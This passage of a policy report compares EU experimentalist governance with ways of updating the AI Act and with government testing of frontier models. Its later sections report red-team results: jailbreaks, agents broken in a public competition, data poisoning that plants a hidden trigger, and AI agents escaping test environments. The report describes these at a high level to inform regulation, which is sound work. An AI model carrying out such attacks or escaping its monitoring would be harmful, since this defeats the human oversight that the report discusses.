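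The parties then had to choose a type of auction. In an explicit auction, a trader buys electricity and space on the cable between two countries separately, so has to guess how prices in the two countries will differ. In an implicit auction, the exchange sells both together. The Commission preferred implicit auctions in principle but doubted in 2001 that they were feasible soon. Those in Spain and the Nordic countries each relied on a single power exchange, and national exchanges elsewhere refused to merge. Regional groups tested alternatives to a merger, and a project linking France, Belgium and the Netherlands showed that separate exchanges could cooperate. The European association of generators and suppliers reversed its position, and by 2007 most regions were moving toward implicit auctions.

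The regions still had to be linked to one another. Under "volume coupling", a central calculation decides only how much power crosses each border, and the exchanges set their own prices. Under "price coupling", one algorithm calculates flows and prices together. Germany supported volume coupling, which required less harmonisation, and many experts thought it plausible. But a German-Danish trial twice failed to launch and then produced economically incoherent results. When flows and prices are calculated separately, power can flow from the country with higher prices to the one with lower prices. An expert group recommended price coupling in 2009, the forum endorsed it, and a binding regulation followed in 2015. The EU's energy regulators' agency, ACER, estimates the benefit at about €1 billion a year.

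In each case, a practical trial came before the agreement, and important participants changed their minds. The failed German-Danish trial is especially good evidence of learning, because it ruled out an option that well-informed people had taken seriously.

### How many years a revision takes

| Rule | Earlier version | Revised version | Interval | Main basis for the revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
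| Boundaries for "good" water | 2008 | 2013, then 2018 and 2024 | 5 to 6 years | Comparison of national methods |
| List of surface-water pollutants | 2013 | 2026 | 13 years | New scientific evidence |
| Access to cross-border cables | 2003 | 2015 | 12 years | Regional trials |
| Environmental impact assessment | 1985 | 1997 | 12 years | Reports on the first version |

The directive on environmental impact assessment requires governments to examine a large project's environmental effects before approving it. The Commission found that early assessments often neglected alternatives to the project, so an amendment required developers to describe the main alternatives they had studied and explain their choice. A second set of amendments, in 2003, mostly implemented an international treaty, so only some of the directive's revisions responded to its own results.

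In electricity, the parties learned faster than they made rules. They settled on implicit auctions by 2007 and on price coupling two years later, but the binding regulation took another six years. The Commission issued it under powers it already had, with the approval of a committee of national officials. Delegated power alone did not make the process quick, because the rules were technically detailed and many parties had to agree on them.

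Even simpler reviews are slow when they go country by country. The Commission began "structured dialogues" on water with member states in November 2025, and Germany was the first to finish, in October 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU and Germany pledge stronger controls on pollution, water scarcity amid crises* (2026).

### Disputes over honesty, accountability and credit

The theory's inventors themselves acknowledged a weak point, which is that participants may not disclose failure. Fossum also questions the theory's account of why the people involved would behave as it predicts. A minister who reports dirty rivers may face criticism at home and legal action from Brussels, while one who reports optimistically may face neither. Sabel and Zeitlin reply that the penalty default makes refusal unattractive and that peers know enough to notice a bad explanation.

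The two regimes suggest that this reply holds mainly where someone else can check the results. Power exchanges record prices and flows every day, so the German-Danish failure became obvious whether or not anyone admitted it. In water, intercalibration compared the tests themselves, which left less room for generous grading. A regulator that depends on a participant's own account of a hidden problem has no such records or test comparisons to check it against.

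Critics also worry about who is responsible for the rules. *Experimentalist governance in the EU*, a 2012 critique by the political scientist Tanja Börzel, asks whether the method solves the EU's democratic deficit or makes it worse. Working groups that the water directive does not mention write guidance, and officials can later make some of it binding, so a voter who dislikes the result would struggle to find out who chose it.

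Sabel and Zeitlin argue that the usual form of accountability, in which a legislature instructs an agency and checks whether it complied, can't work when the agency's experience is supposed to change the instructions. Instead, they say, the agency should have to explain its choices to knowledgeable peers and face challenges in court. Publishing the comparisons also gives opposition parties and campaigners better arguments against their own government. They concede that none of this automatically produces democratic outcomes. Peers may also be lenient with one another, since each will be reviewed in turn.

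Any success is also hard to attribute to the method. Sabel and Zeitlin did not try to assess effectiveness in 2007 because they thought the evidence was too thin. Electricity policy combined trials and deliberation with legislation and threats under competition law, so nobody can say what the trials would have achieved alone. *Balancing experimentalist and hierarchical governance in European Union electricity and telecommunications regulation* (Mathieu and Rangoni, 2019) describes a mixture of experimentalism and hierarchy in both sectors. Nor do written procedures show how experimentalist a regime is. *Architecture and policy-making* (Rangoni, 2019) argues that officials can use the same procedures in a more experimentalist or a more hierarchical way, depending on how uncertain they are and how widely power is spread.

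The political scientist Burkard Eberlein, who studied the Florence Forum up to 2009, concluded that experimentalist methods matter most at the start, and that ordinary law becomes more important once the parties understand a problem and can see who will win and lose. Rangoni and Zeitlin reply that each solution raised new problems and that the laws kept providing for reviews, which they take as a sign that policymakers still felt uncertain. This is fairly weak evidence, because EU legislators routinely put review clauses into many laws. Reviews also don't always lead to action. In 2013 ACER recommended a new system for compensating grid operators for cross-border flows, and the Commission had not followed up by 2019. Rangoni and Zeitlin explain that the existing system worked reasonably well and that the sums were small, around €200 million a year.

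Their case is more persuasive on the choice of auctions, where they can show what the parties believed before and after a trial. But they don't show that a central authority would have done worse. The Nordic countries already used price coupling, and a powerful EU regulator might have copied them. Zeitlin also helped invent the theory he was testing, so an independent study would be useful.

### What frontier AI lacks

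Frontier AI easily meets the condition of uncertainty. Crum (2025) argues in *Brussels effect or experimentalism* that this uncertainty sets AI apart from earlier digital technologies. He expects the EU's AI Act to become one approach among several, with governments watching one another and copying what works. China, the EU and the United States offer a wider range of approaches to compare than the EU's member states could. But they have no agreed measures of success, no duty to report to one another and no penalty default, so the comparison would rest on whatever each government chose to publish.

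EU member states would find it hard to test different AI rules separately. The Netherlands can manage its lakes differently from Spain and observe the results, but a new AI model can reach users in every member state on the same day. If two countries set different safety duties for it, the developer would probably follow the stricter set everywhere or withhold the model from one country, leaving regulators with little to compare.

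There are also few frontier developers to compare. Crum doubts that the AI market must be concentrated in a few large companies, and he may well be right about the many businesses that build products on other companies' models. Regulators could compare how hundreds of hospitals or schools use the same chatbot, and revise the rules for those uses. But they would learn much less from this about dangers that arise in training the model itself.

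A possible way around this is to apply one rule everywhere and revise it over time. Zeitlin and Rangoni (2022), in *EU Regulation Between Uniformity, Differentiation, and Experimentalism*, call this kind of revision "diachronic" and see a role for it where countries depend heavily on one another and uncertainty is high. For frontier AI, however, the models would change along with the rule. If serious incidents fell after a revision, regulators could not easily tell whether the new rule or the newer models had caused the drop. Some failures, such as an agent that evades its monitoring, might not appear in the incident figures. With AI's time horizons doubling in months, a five-year cycle would also produce lessons about models that hardly anyone still used.

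The penalty default carries over better, because it can work on a single company that knows more than the regulator. A government could, for example, treat a model as dangerous until its developer supplied test results showing otherwise. The developer would then have a reason to disclose what it knew, though the regulator would still have to check that the developer had tested honestly. Unlike a grid operator, whose cables are fixed in place, an AI developer can respond to the threat by keeping its product out of the EU. The fallback therefore has to be less harmful to the developer than losing access to European customers.

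Intercalibration may be the most useful part of these regimes for frontier AI, since it needs several assessors but not many developers. Public testing institutes in different countries could each evaluate the same model, compare where they draw the line between acceptable and dangerous, and tighten the lenient tests. They could repeat this with each major release, which would take weeks or months instead of five years. The institutes would need access to the model before release, and they could still miss a danger that none of them had thought to test for.

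## How the EU AI Act is updated after adoption

Like the water directive, the EU's AI Act sets broad duties and leaves other bodies to work out the details. Under the EU treaties, legislators may let the European Commission change only the "non-essential elements" of a law. The Commission can therefore adjust a number or lengthen a list, but only the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, can ban a practice or create a new category of risk.

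*Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, by Tom Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, separates three levels at which a duty can change. For software that ranks job applicants, the Act requires accuracy and robustness, a technical standard would turn that requirement into procedures, and the company's engineers would then choose particular tests. Engineers can change a test without waiting for a new standard, and a standards body can revise a standard without an amendment to the Act. A comprehensive law can therefore stay the same while the standards and tests under it change, provided that those standards and tests exist.

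### Risk tiers and a late addition

The Act sorts most AI by what people use it for. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It places heavy duties on the makers of "high-risk" systems, who must manage risks, keep documentation and allow for human oversight. High-risk systems are either safety components of regulated products such as lifts and toys (Annex I) or systems used in eight sensitive areas, including hiring, policing and border control (Annex III). Companies that offer chatbots or image generators must disclose that people are dealing with AI. Most other systems face few specific duties. Crum counts 44 of the Act's 113 articles on high-risk systems and one on the bans.

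This scheme uses a system's area of use as a proxy for its level of danger. A hiring tool is high-risk because employers use it for hiring, whether or not anyone has measured the harm it does. This works reasonably well for a product with one purpose, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose to classify.

Member states began discussing rules for general-purpose AI models in 2022, a year after the Commission's proposal left them out. After ChatGPT came out that November, Parliament pressed for rules that covered the models themselves. France, Germany and Italy argued late in 2023 that developers should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. That December, the negotiators agreed on a separate chapter for these models. Every provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, and providers of the most capable models also have to test them, reduce their risks and report serious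 incidents.

So the first draft of a law meant to cover AI in general had no rules for what became AI's most important product. Legislators could add them easily only because they were still negotiating. The EU's slowness counts against it on any measure of lag, but it happened to help here, because if ChatGPT had appeared two years later, the EU would have had to amend a law it had already adopted.

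### Who can change what

| Route | Who acts | On what evidence | Time | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Technical progress, or risk criteria in the Act | Drafting, then 3 to 6 months for objections | Apparently none on the high-risk list or the computing threshold |
| Guidelines | Commission | Consultation | About 3 months for general-purpose models | Yes, in 2025 |
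| Technical standards | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Agreement among experts | More than 3 years | Not ready when legislators amended the Act |
| Code of Practice | Independent experts, then companies that choose to sign | Current practice and comments on drafts | About 9 months | Published in 2025, not revised |
| Scheduled review | Commission | Its own evaluation | Yearly for some lists, every four years for the whole Act | Cited in support of new bans |
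| Amendment | Parliament and Council | Whatever persuades them | 8 months for the Digital Omnibus | Once, in 2026 |

### Delegated acts and the computing threshold

A delegated act allows the Commission to change part of a law under a power that legislators gave it. The Commission consults national experts and then adopts the text. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets out the current wording of the Act, which gives Parliament and the Council three months after adoption to object. Either can extend that period by another three months, and either can also revoke the power itself. The main powers last for five years from August 2024 and renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

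The Commission can use this route to add a use to the high-risk list, but only within the eight existing areas and only if the new use is at least as risky as those already there. Companion chatbots, for example, fit none of the eight areas well, so the EU would probably have to amend the Act to treat them all as high-risk. China's regulators, by contrast, wrote a rule for them under existing statutes.

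The power that matters most for frontier AI concerns the threshold of 10^25 training operations, above which the Act presumes systemic risk. A common way to estimate the number of operations is

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

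Both developers and the Commission can correct the threshold's mistakes. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a provider above the threshold may contest the classification if it can show that the model's capabilities pose no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate individual models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Designation is probably the quickest way to reach a small but dangerous model, since it doesn't require changing the law. But someone has to notice the model first, and developers below the threshold have to tell the regulator much less.

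The Commission must also amend the threshold when technical change requires it. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission made reviewing the threshold one of its priorities for the year in an internal note from February 2026, but set aside work on the criteria for systemic risk. The Commission's online text, *Article 51*, still sets the threshold at 10^25. Updating the number first is understandable because it is easy to change, but better criteria would do more to reduce the regulator's dependence on the threshold.

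### Guidelines and missing standards

Guidelines are the simplest tool. The Commission writes them alone, and they do not bind courts. The Act defines a general-purpose model vaguely, so in July 2025 the Commission said it would normally count a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and could generate language, images or video. The Commission can change that figure without asking Parliament, even though the figure largely determines who has duties under the Act.

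The Commission is sometimes slow to use this freedom. The Act required it to issue guidelines by 2 February 2026 on which systems count as high-risk, and the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) reported the next day that they were late.

Technical standards were the weakest part of the design. If a company follows a "harmonised" standard, authorities presume that its product complies with the law. In May 2023, the Commission asked the two main European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. The bodies need broad agreement among national delegations on each text, and they missed the deadline. Makers of high-risk systems therefore faced binding duties with no agreed way to show that they had met them.

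### How the Code of Practice was written

For general-purpose models, the Act uses a Code of Practice instead of standards, at least for now. The AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, appointed independent experts to write it and invited comments from nearly a thousand companies, academics and campaigners. Work began in September 2024. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) dates the three drafts to November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text to 10 July 2025. The final text was due in May but still came out three weeks before the duties applied.

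The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk, requires each developer to write a safety framework and reassess it at least once a year. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), counts 40 measures in all.

The Code was quicker than the standards partly because it covers a narrower subject and few companies. It was also quicker because the expert chairs could settle disputed wording themselves, while the standards bodies needed agreement among national delegations. The trade-off is that the Code has less legal force, because a company that follows it gets no presumption of compliance.

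Signing the Code is voluntary, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, non-signers must explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code, and can expect more requests for information and for access to their models. This is a mild penalty default. A stronger one is the Commission's power to impose common rules if it finds a code inadequate.

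The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and no large Chinese developer is listed. There were 29 signatories in February, so some companies have left, though the biggest developers stayed.

Nobody has revised the Code's text so far. The AI Office must review it at least every two years and can propose earlier updates if technology, risks or experience justify them. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about a hundredfold over two years. A revision doesn't automatically bind existing signatories, because the AI Office has to invite them to sign again, and any of them can withdraw. Signatories can therefore slow the Code's tightening by threatening to leave.

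In practice, the Code changes mainly through interpretation. A taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, first met on 30 January 2026 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice*). By July it had met four times, and the fourth meeting covered how to carry out specific safety and copyright measures. In October the Commission published a legal study, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), on who inside a company should oversee, own, monitor and check systemic risk, with a detailed checklist for companies. The study found that the central measure of the Code's commitment on risk responsibility still needed clarification, more than a year after companies had signed it.

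Interpretation is quick and needs no new signatures, but it is harder for outsiders to follow than a published amendment. It also happens in a group that includes the regulated companies.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025, is the first amendment to the Act. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that Parliament voted on amendments in March 2026 and adopted the agreed text on 16 June. The Council adopted it on 29 June, the presidents of both institutions signed it on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July.

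| Duty | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in the eight sensitive areas | 2 Aug 2026 | 2 Dec 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 Aug 2027 | 2 Aug 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 Aug 2026 | 2 Dec 2026 |
| National sandboxes | 2 Aug 2026 | 2 Aug 2027 |
| Bans on AI for sexual images without consent and child abuse material | None | 2 Dec 2026 |

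The delay also affects which systems the rules cover after it ends. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design, and later copies of the same model are exempt too. A hiring tool launched in 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

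The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, and the Commission gained its power to enforce them on 2 August 2026 as planned. Legislators also gave the AI Office sole charge of many systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group. For those systems, it can inspect offices, order access and impose daily penalties.

The amendment took eight months from proposal to entry into force, which is fast, and only about a month longer than China's companion rule. The approaching deadline helped, because if Parliament and the Council had not agreed by 2 August, high-risk duties would have applied without standards, which almost nobody wanted. The slowest part was a dispute over classification. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that negotiators missed their April target because they disagreed about the list of regulated products. They eventually moved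 machinery from the Act's main high-risk regime to the EU's machinery law.

### Learning, missing standards or pressure

The legislators said they delayed the high-risk duties because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. This is true and would be enough to justify the delay. They can't have based it on experience with the duties, because no company had yet had to comply with them.

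The Commission's original proposal fitted that reason better than the final text does. It would have started the duties some months after the Commission confirmed that standards were available, or on the new dates at the latest. Parliament and the Council kept only the dates. Fixed dates make it easier for companies to plan, but if the standards are late again, either the duties will begin without them or legislators will have to postpone the duties a second time.

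The Omnibus also made changes that weren't due to missing standards. It softened a duty to train staff in AI, reduced the information that companies put in a public database, and extended concessions for small firms to somewhat larger ones. The training duty had applied since February 2025, so changing it might count as learning from experience. But the evidence was mostly what companies had told the Commission about the burden, which they had an obvious interest in reducing.

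Political pressure came before any of this. By August 2025, Crum was reporting that objections from Washington, together with similar signals from European companies and politicians, had led the Commission to consider a pause. The effects of pressure and missing standards are hard to separate, since companies that wanted a delay could point to the missing standards as a real problem. Most plausibly, the missing standards made some delay almost unavoidable, while pressure determined what else went into the law.

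The new bans are the best example of legislators responding to harm. They cover "nudification" apps, which make realistic sexual images of real people without their consent, and AI that produces child sexual abuse material. The Commission had not proposed them. Parliament and the Council added them during the negotiations, after users of xAI's chatbot Grok produced large numbers of such images around the start of 2026. The lag was about eleven months counted from then, but the first notorious nudification app appeared in 2019.

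In the recitals, legislators linked the bans to the Commission's duty to review the list of prohibited practices every year. The review may have made the amendment easier to justify, but the public scandal was probably a much bigger cause.

The wording of the bans also allows their requirements to tighten somewhat without an amendment. A provider whose system could foreseeably produce such images must have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, and the recitals measure adequacy by the state of the art, so the standard rises as filters improve. Regulators therefore need enough expertise to know what the state of the art is.

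### Is the Act open-ended by design?

Crum argues that the Act is more a procedure for developing standards than a set of fixed ones. He finds little in it that is concrete apart from the bans, a public register and a few disclosure duties. Companies keep considerable freedom as long as they document and justify their choices. The regulator can fine a company only after identifying a risk and giving the company a chance to respond and correct it.

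Crum also sees two competing strategies in the Act. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, while the AI Office supervises general-purpose models centrally. If regulators made the models safe enough, many risks in the products built on them would shrink. Alternatively, regulation could focus on products and, through them, limit what model developers can do. Crum thinks either strategy could come to dominate, and that some provisions may grow into a large regulatory system while others have no practical effect.

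The Omnibus partly supports this prediction. The central strategy is in operation and now includes more powers, while the high-risk rules, which take up far more of the Act, do not yet apply.

But an open-ended text is not necessarily experimental. Crum wrote before most of the duties applied, so he could show that the Act allowed for learning but couldn't show that any had happened. The Omnibus departed from Sabel and Zeitlin's cycle because it changed the high-risk rules before there were any results to compare. Vague duties can also favour those with the most legal resources, or postpone a conflict that legislators couldn't resolve.

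Crum is more persuasive on where the rules' content comes from. He observes that the Act hardly identifies the systemic risks that dominate debate about advanced AI. A recital mentions several, including biological weapons and models that copy themselves, but the operative articles don't list them. The Code names four risks for every developer to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The AI Office could add a fifth in a revised Code without amending the Act.

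### How a test result would reach legislators

*Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* borrows its main image from the sociologist James Coleman, whose bathtub-shaped diagram links changes in a whole society to the behaviour of individuals. Legal pressure runs down one side of the tub, from the Act to developers. Developers adapt, and evidence of what worked runs up the other side. For the maker of a hiring tool, the upward journey would look roughly like this:

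1. The company tries to test for "human oversight" or robustness and finds that the legal requirement is unclear or doesn't fit its product.
2. A national authority learns of the problem through a sandbox, or an outside auditor finds it and passes it on.
3. The AI Office, a board of national representatives and an advisory forum of companies and civil society groups combine such findings into advice.
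4. The Commission changes a delegated or implementing act, or proposes an amendment.

Many findings would never reach an authority. Makers of many high-risk systems are allowed to assess their own compliance, and *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* acknowledges that most of the learning then stays inside the company. Findings that do reach an authority may be hard to combine, since companies can use different tests and formats. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues suggest shared software in which lawyers and engineers record each requirement, the test for it and the result. They say this would help with individual cases but concede that combining evidence across many cases remains an unsolved design problem.

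The organisations that pass information to the Commission also filter it. The AI Office is part of the Commission and reports to it, but also enforces the rules and advises companies. An official there who found that a rule was failing might have to criticise a superior's policy. The Act also does not specify how much evidence should lead to a change, or require the Commission to respond to a particular finding.

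The map also shows the Commission as the only body able to adapt the rules, but the Commission can only propose amendments, and Parliament and the Council decide. Those two institutions added the nudification bans after news reports, without waiting for evidence from sandboxes and advisory bodies.

The route is much shorter for frontier models because developers report directly to the AI Office, and it now appears to be in use. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 16 November the AI Office briefed the advisory forum on AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, with the heads of the national board and the scientific panel taking part. No rule has yet changed as a result.

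The evidence entering this shorter route is still uneven. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers test for biological risks with different methods, baselines and report formats, so their results are hard to compare. They also address special access programmes, in which selected users may get a model with different safeguards, less consistently. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, adds that developers make important judgements, such as when to stop testing, without having to disclose them as judgements. A regulator that receives only the final result can't easily tell whether the model is safe or the testing was too short to reveal a risk. Intercalibration solved a similar problem for water, but only after countries had submitted their methods for comparison.

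### Standing powers and early classifications

The best argument for a comprehensive law is that its powers are ready when a problem appears. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. When AI agents escaped from test environments that summer, the Commission could question OpenAI and Anthropic without needing a new law.

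The drawback is that legislators have to choose categories before they know which ones will matter. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues warn against "premature closure", or standards so detailed that they can't adapt and soon need further standards to patch them. The opposite danger is having no agreed standard, which left the high-risk duties too uncertain to apply on time. A sensible compromise is a short common core of requirements that companies can follow now, with the detailed tests and pass marks left open to revision.

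The Omnibus added a list of codes for types of AI, which authorities will use to record which systems an outside auditor is competent to assess. The list puts "agentic AI" under emerging technologies that no other code covers, although most current agents run on general-purpose models, which have their own code. The Commission can correct this by delegated act, which makes this category easier to fix than some others.

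It can't do the same for the Act's basic distinction between a model and a system built on it. If a start-up builds an agent on OpenAI's model, a national authority will usually supervise the agent while the AI Office supervises the model. When the agent causes harm, the two regulators first have to work out whether the fault lies in the model, the start-up's software or the way they interact. Changing that distinction would take another amendment, and companies on both sides have already organised their compliance around it.

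## What regulators have learned about generative AI

The AI Office can now demand information from the developers of the most capable models. To use that power well, its officials must know what to ask for and recognize incomplete answers. Sheehan defends narrow rules on the grounds that regulators learn these things by writing and applying one rule after another. That claim can be tested, because public bodies in Britain and the United States have learned a great deal about the same models without writing any rules for them.

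### Five parts of expertise

"Expertise" is too vague to compare across countries, but outsiders can check five parts of it. A public body needs technical staff who can build or attack a model. It needs access to models before release, ideally including versions without the usual safeguards. It needs the means to run tests, including computing power and specialists such as chemists, who can judge whether a model's instructions would work. Filings and incident reports give it a record of many products over time. Its officials learn from enforcement how companies behave when challenged.

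| | CAC and technical bodies (China) | AI Office (EU) | AI Security Institute (UK) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Spread across several institutes and laboratories | More than 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers and economists | More than 100 technical staff | Largest group of model testers in the US government |
| Access before release | Filing before public launch | Notice of the largest models, and a legal power to request access for evaluations | Voluntary | Voluntary, with five developers |
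| Testing | Developers test, officials check, institutes run benchmarks | Partly through contractors | More than 30 models | Regular, but with a reported pause in publication |
| Records | Hundreds of generative AI filings | Model documentation and incident reports | Its own test results | Its own test results |
| Enforcement | Extensive, mainly over content | First information requests in August 2026 | None | None |

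The British numbers are the most detailed. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to the annual report of its parent ministry, DSIT (2026). The institute puts its funding at £66 million a year and has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces another £120 million.

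The AI Office's headcount looks similar, but the European Commission's figure includes lawyers, economists and policy officers. In 2025 the office also invited bids for about €9 million of outside help to test for risks such as weapons and loss of control. Hiring contractors is quicker than recruiting staff, though much of what they learn may stay with them when the contract ends.

China's expertise is the hardest to count because no single body holds it. CAICT, a research academy under the industry ministry, tests models, and so does the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which also builds them. CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, supports the CAC. The China AI Safety and Development Association describes itself as China's counterpart to the British institute. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the association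 mainly represents China abroad and does no testing itself. Several of its members do run tests, but the quality of those tests is sometimes unclear.

These bodies now have a formal role in writing standards. According to AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, the national cybersecurity standards committee set up a working group on AI safety in March 2026. The head of the Shanghai laboratory chairs it, and the vice-chairs include staff from CNCERT, CAICT and a research institute of the public security ministry.

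### What Chinese filings and checks revealed

The CAC has the longest record of products. It had accepted filings for 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025. Officials can see from the filings who offers a model, which datasets the developer reported and which products share an underlying model. Neither the British institute nor CAISI has a comparable inventory.

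The filings probably reveal much less about how models fail, including which safeguards break and how often. A developer has to reach the pass marks before it can expect approval, so nearly every self-assessment probably reports success.

CAC officials partly make up for this by testing models themselves. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that they put batches of questions to each model during the review. An employee at a Hangzhou company told the paper that its model failed the first time for reasons that weren't very clear, and the company had to guess what to change. The model passed months later. The officials evidently had a working test and were willing to fail a company. But if they didn't explain the failure, the company learned mostly how to satisfy them.

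Enforcement revealed how many products were operating outside the system. In spring 2025 the CAC began a campaign against the misuse of AI, including unfiled services, poor control of training data and missing labels. In June it announced that it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 pieces of content. These figures show that the authorities can find and remove products on a large scale, but they don't measure what share of AI-generated content lacked a label or how often platforms mislabelled genuine photographs. An official revising the labelling rule would need to know both.

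### What government testing found

Britain's clearest finding is that AI safeguards have improved but still fail. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarises two years of tests, which found vulnerabilities in every system tested. The testers looked for "universal jailbreaks", methods that get a model to answer almost any forbidden request. According to Computer Weekly, the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours, although protection varied widely between systems. A few hours of expert work will deter a casual user but not a determined group.

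*Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) describes biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic that exposed dozens of vulnerabilities, which the institute then worked with developers to fix. Beaumont was the institute's director at the time, so this is the institute's account of its own success. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) reports that testers got models to share instructions for making chemical and biological weapons, and to plan and carry out cyberattacks.

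Dangerous capabilities grew during the same period. Computer Weekly reports that models completed about half of the institute's apprentice-level cyber tasks by late 2025, up from under 10% two years earlier. In the institute's experiment on political persuasion, which had more than 76,000 participants, training a model to persuade or prompting it well increased its persuasiveness more than using a larger model did. A threshold based on training compute would therefore be a poor way to find the most persuasive models. The most persuasive versions also tended to be less accurate.

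Another lesson concerns how hard a tester has to try. In a public competition that the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan, people made about 1.8 million attempts to make AI agents break their rules, and about 62,000 succeeded. That is a success rate of 3.4%, which sounds fairly low. But if each attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

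At a success rate of 3.4% per attempt, an attacker has about a 50% chance of succeeding within 20 attempts and a 97% chance within 100. A tester who stopped after ten attempts would find nothing about 70% of the time. These figures are only a rough guide, because real attempts aren't independent: attackers learn from failure and copy one another. Still, a rule that fixes the size of a test also limits what the test can find. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports a related conclusion the institute later reached about cyber risk, quoting its advice that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

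Testing can also expose a weakness in another country's rules. In 2025 the institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 malicious documents could plant a hidden trigger in a model, whether the model had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. China's technical standard of February 2024 tells developers to reject a data source if more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful. In a source with millions of documents, 250 would be far below that limit. The limit can keep banned content rare, but it gives almost no protection against deliberate sabotage. The trigger in the experiment only made models produce gibberish, however, and the largest models may behave differently.

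The AI Security Institute has also tested safeguards for open-weight models, which anyone can download. In October 2026 it reported that removing dangerous data before training worked well for open-weight protein models, but that fine-tuning (further training on new data) might undo the protection. A regulator that accepts data filtering as a safeguard would therefore have to fine-tune the model and test it again.

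CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, can test open-weight models without anyone's permission. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. That gap is too large to be a quirk of the test. But the American government regards DeepSeek as a strategic competitor, so an outside replication would be more convincing than a second report from CAISI.

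The US Department of Energy's nuclear security agency and national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risk in a Top Secret environment since April 2024, according to *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*, from the American non-profit Asia Society. They then helped Anthropic build software that detects dangerous nuclear questions. The officials could judge the models' answers because they had worked on nuclear weapons for decades, long before there were any rules on generative AI.

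### Did narrow rules build this expertise?

The British case is strong evidence against the strongest version of Sheehan's argument. *From Turing to Tomorrow* recounts that Britain set up its institute in 2023 while declining to regulate the development of frontier AI. Within about two years, the institute had published more evidence on dangerous capabilities than the CAC had produced through its successive rules.

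Money and hiring explain much of this. The institute had enough computing power to run demanding tests. It also recruited people from leading laboratories, although *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that the institute pays less than the private sector. But it also needed developers to hand over models before release, which they did voluntarily, partly because they received useful test results for free.

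The companies may also have granted access in the hope of avoiding binding rules, which the government that came to power in 2024 had promised for the most powerful models. If so, voluntary access depended somewhat on the prospect of a rule that nobody had written. The published record doesn't show how much this mattered to the companies.

Regulators learn different things from enforcing binding rules than from voluntary testing. A voluntary institute deals with developers that choose to work with it, while the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has a list of hundreds of services, including some from companies that would never have volunteered. Only a body with binding rules learns which duties companies misunderstand, which they evade and how they react to a penalty. British testers can explain how to break a safeguard but have never had to prove in court that a company should have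 built a better one.

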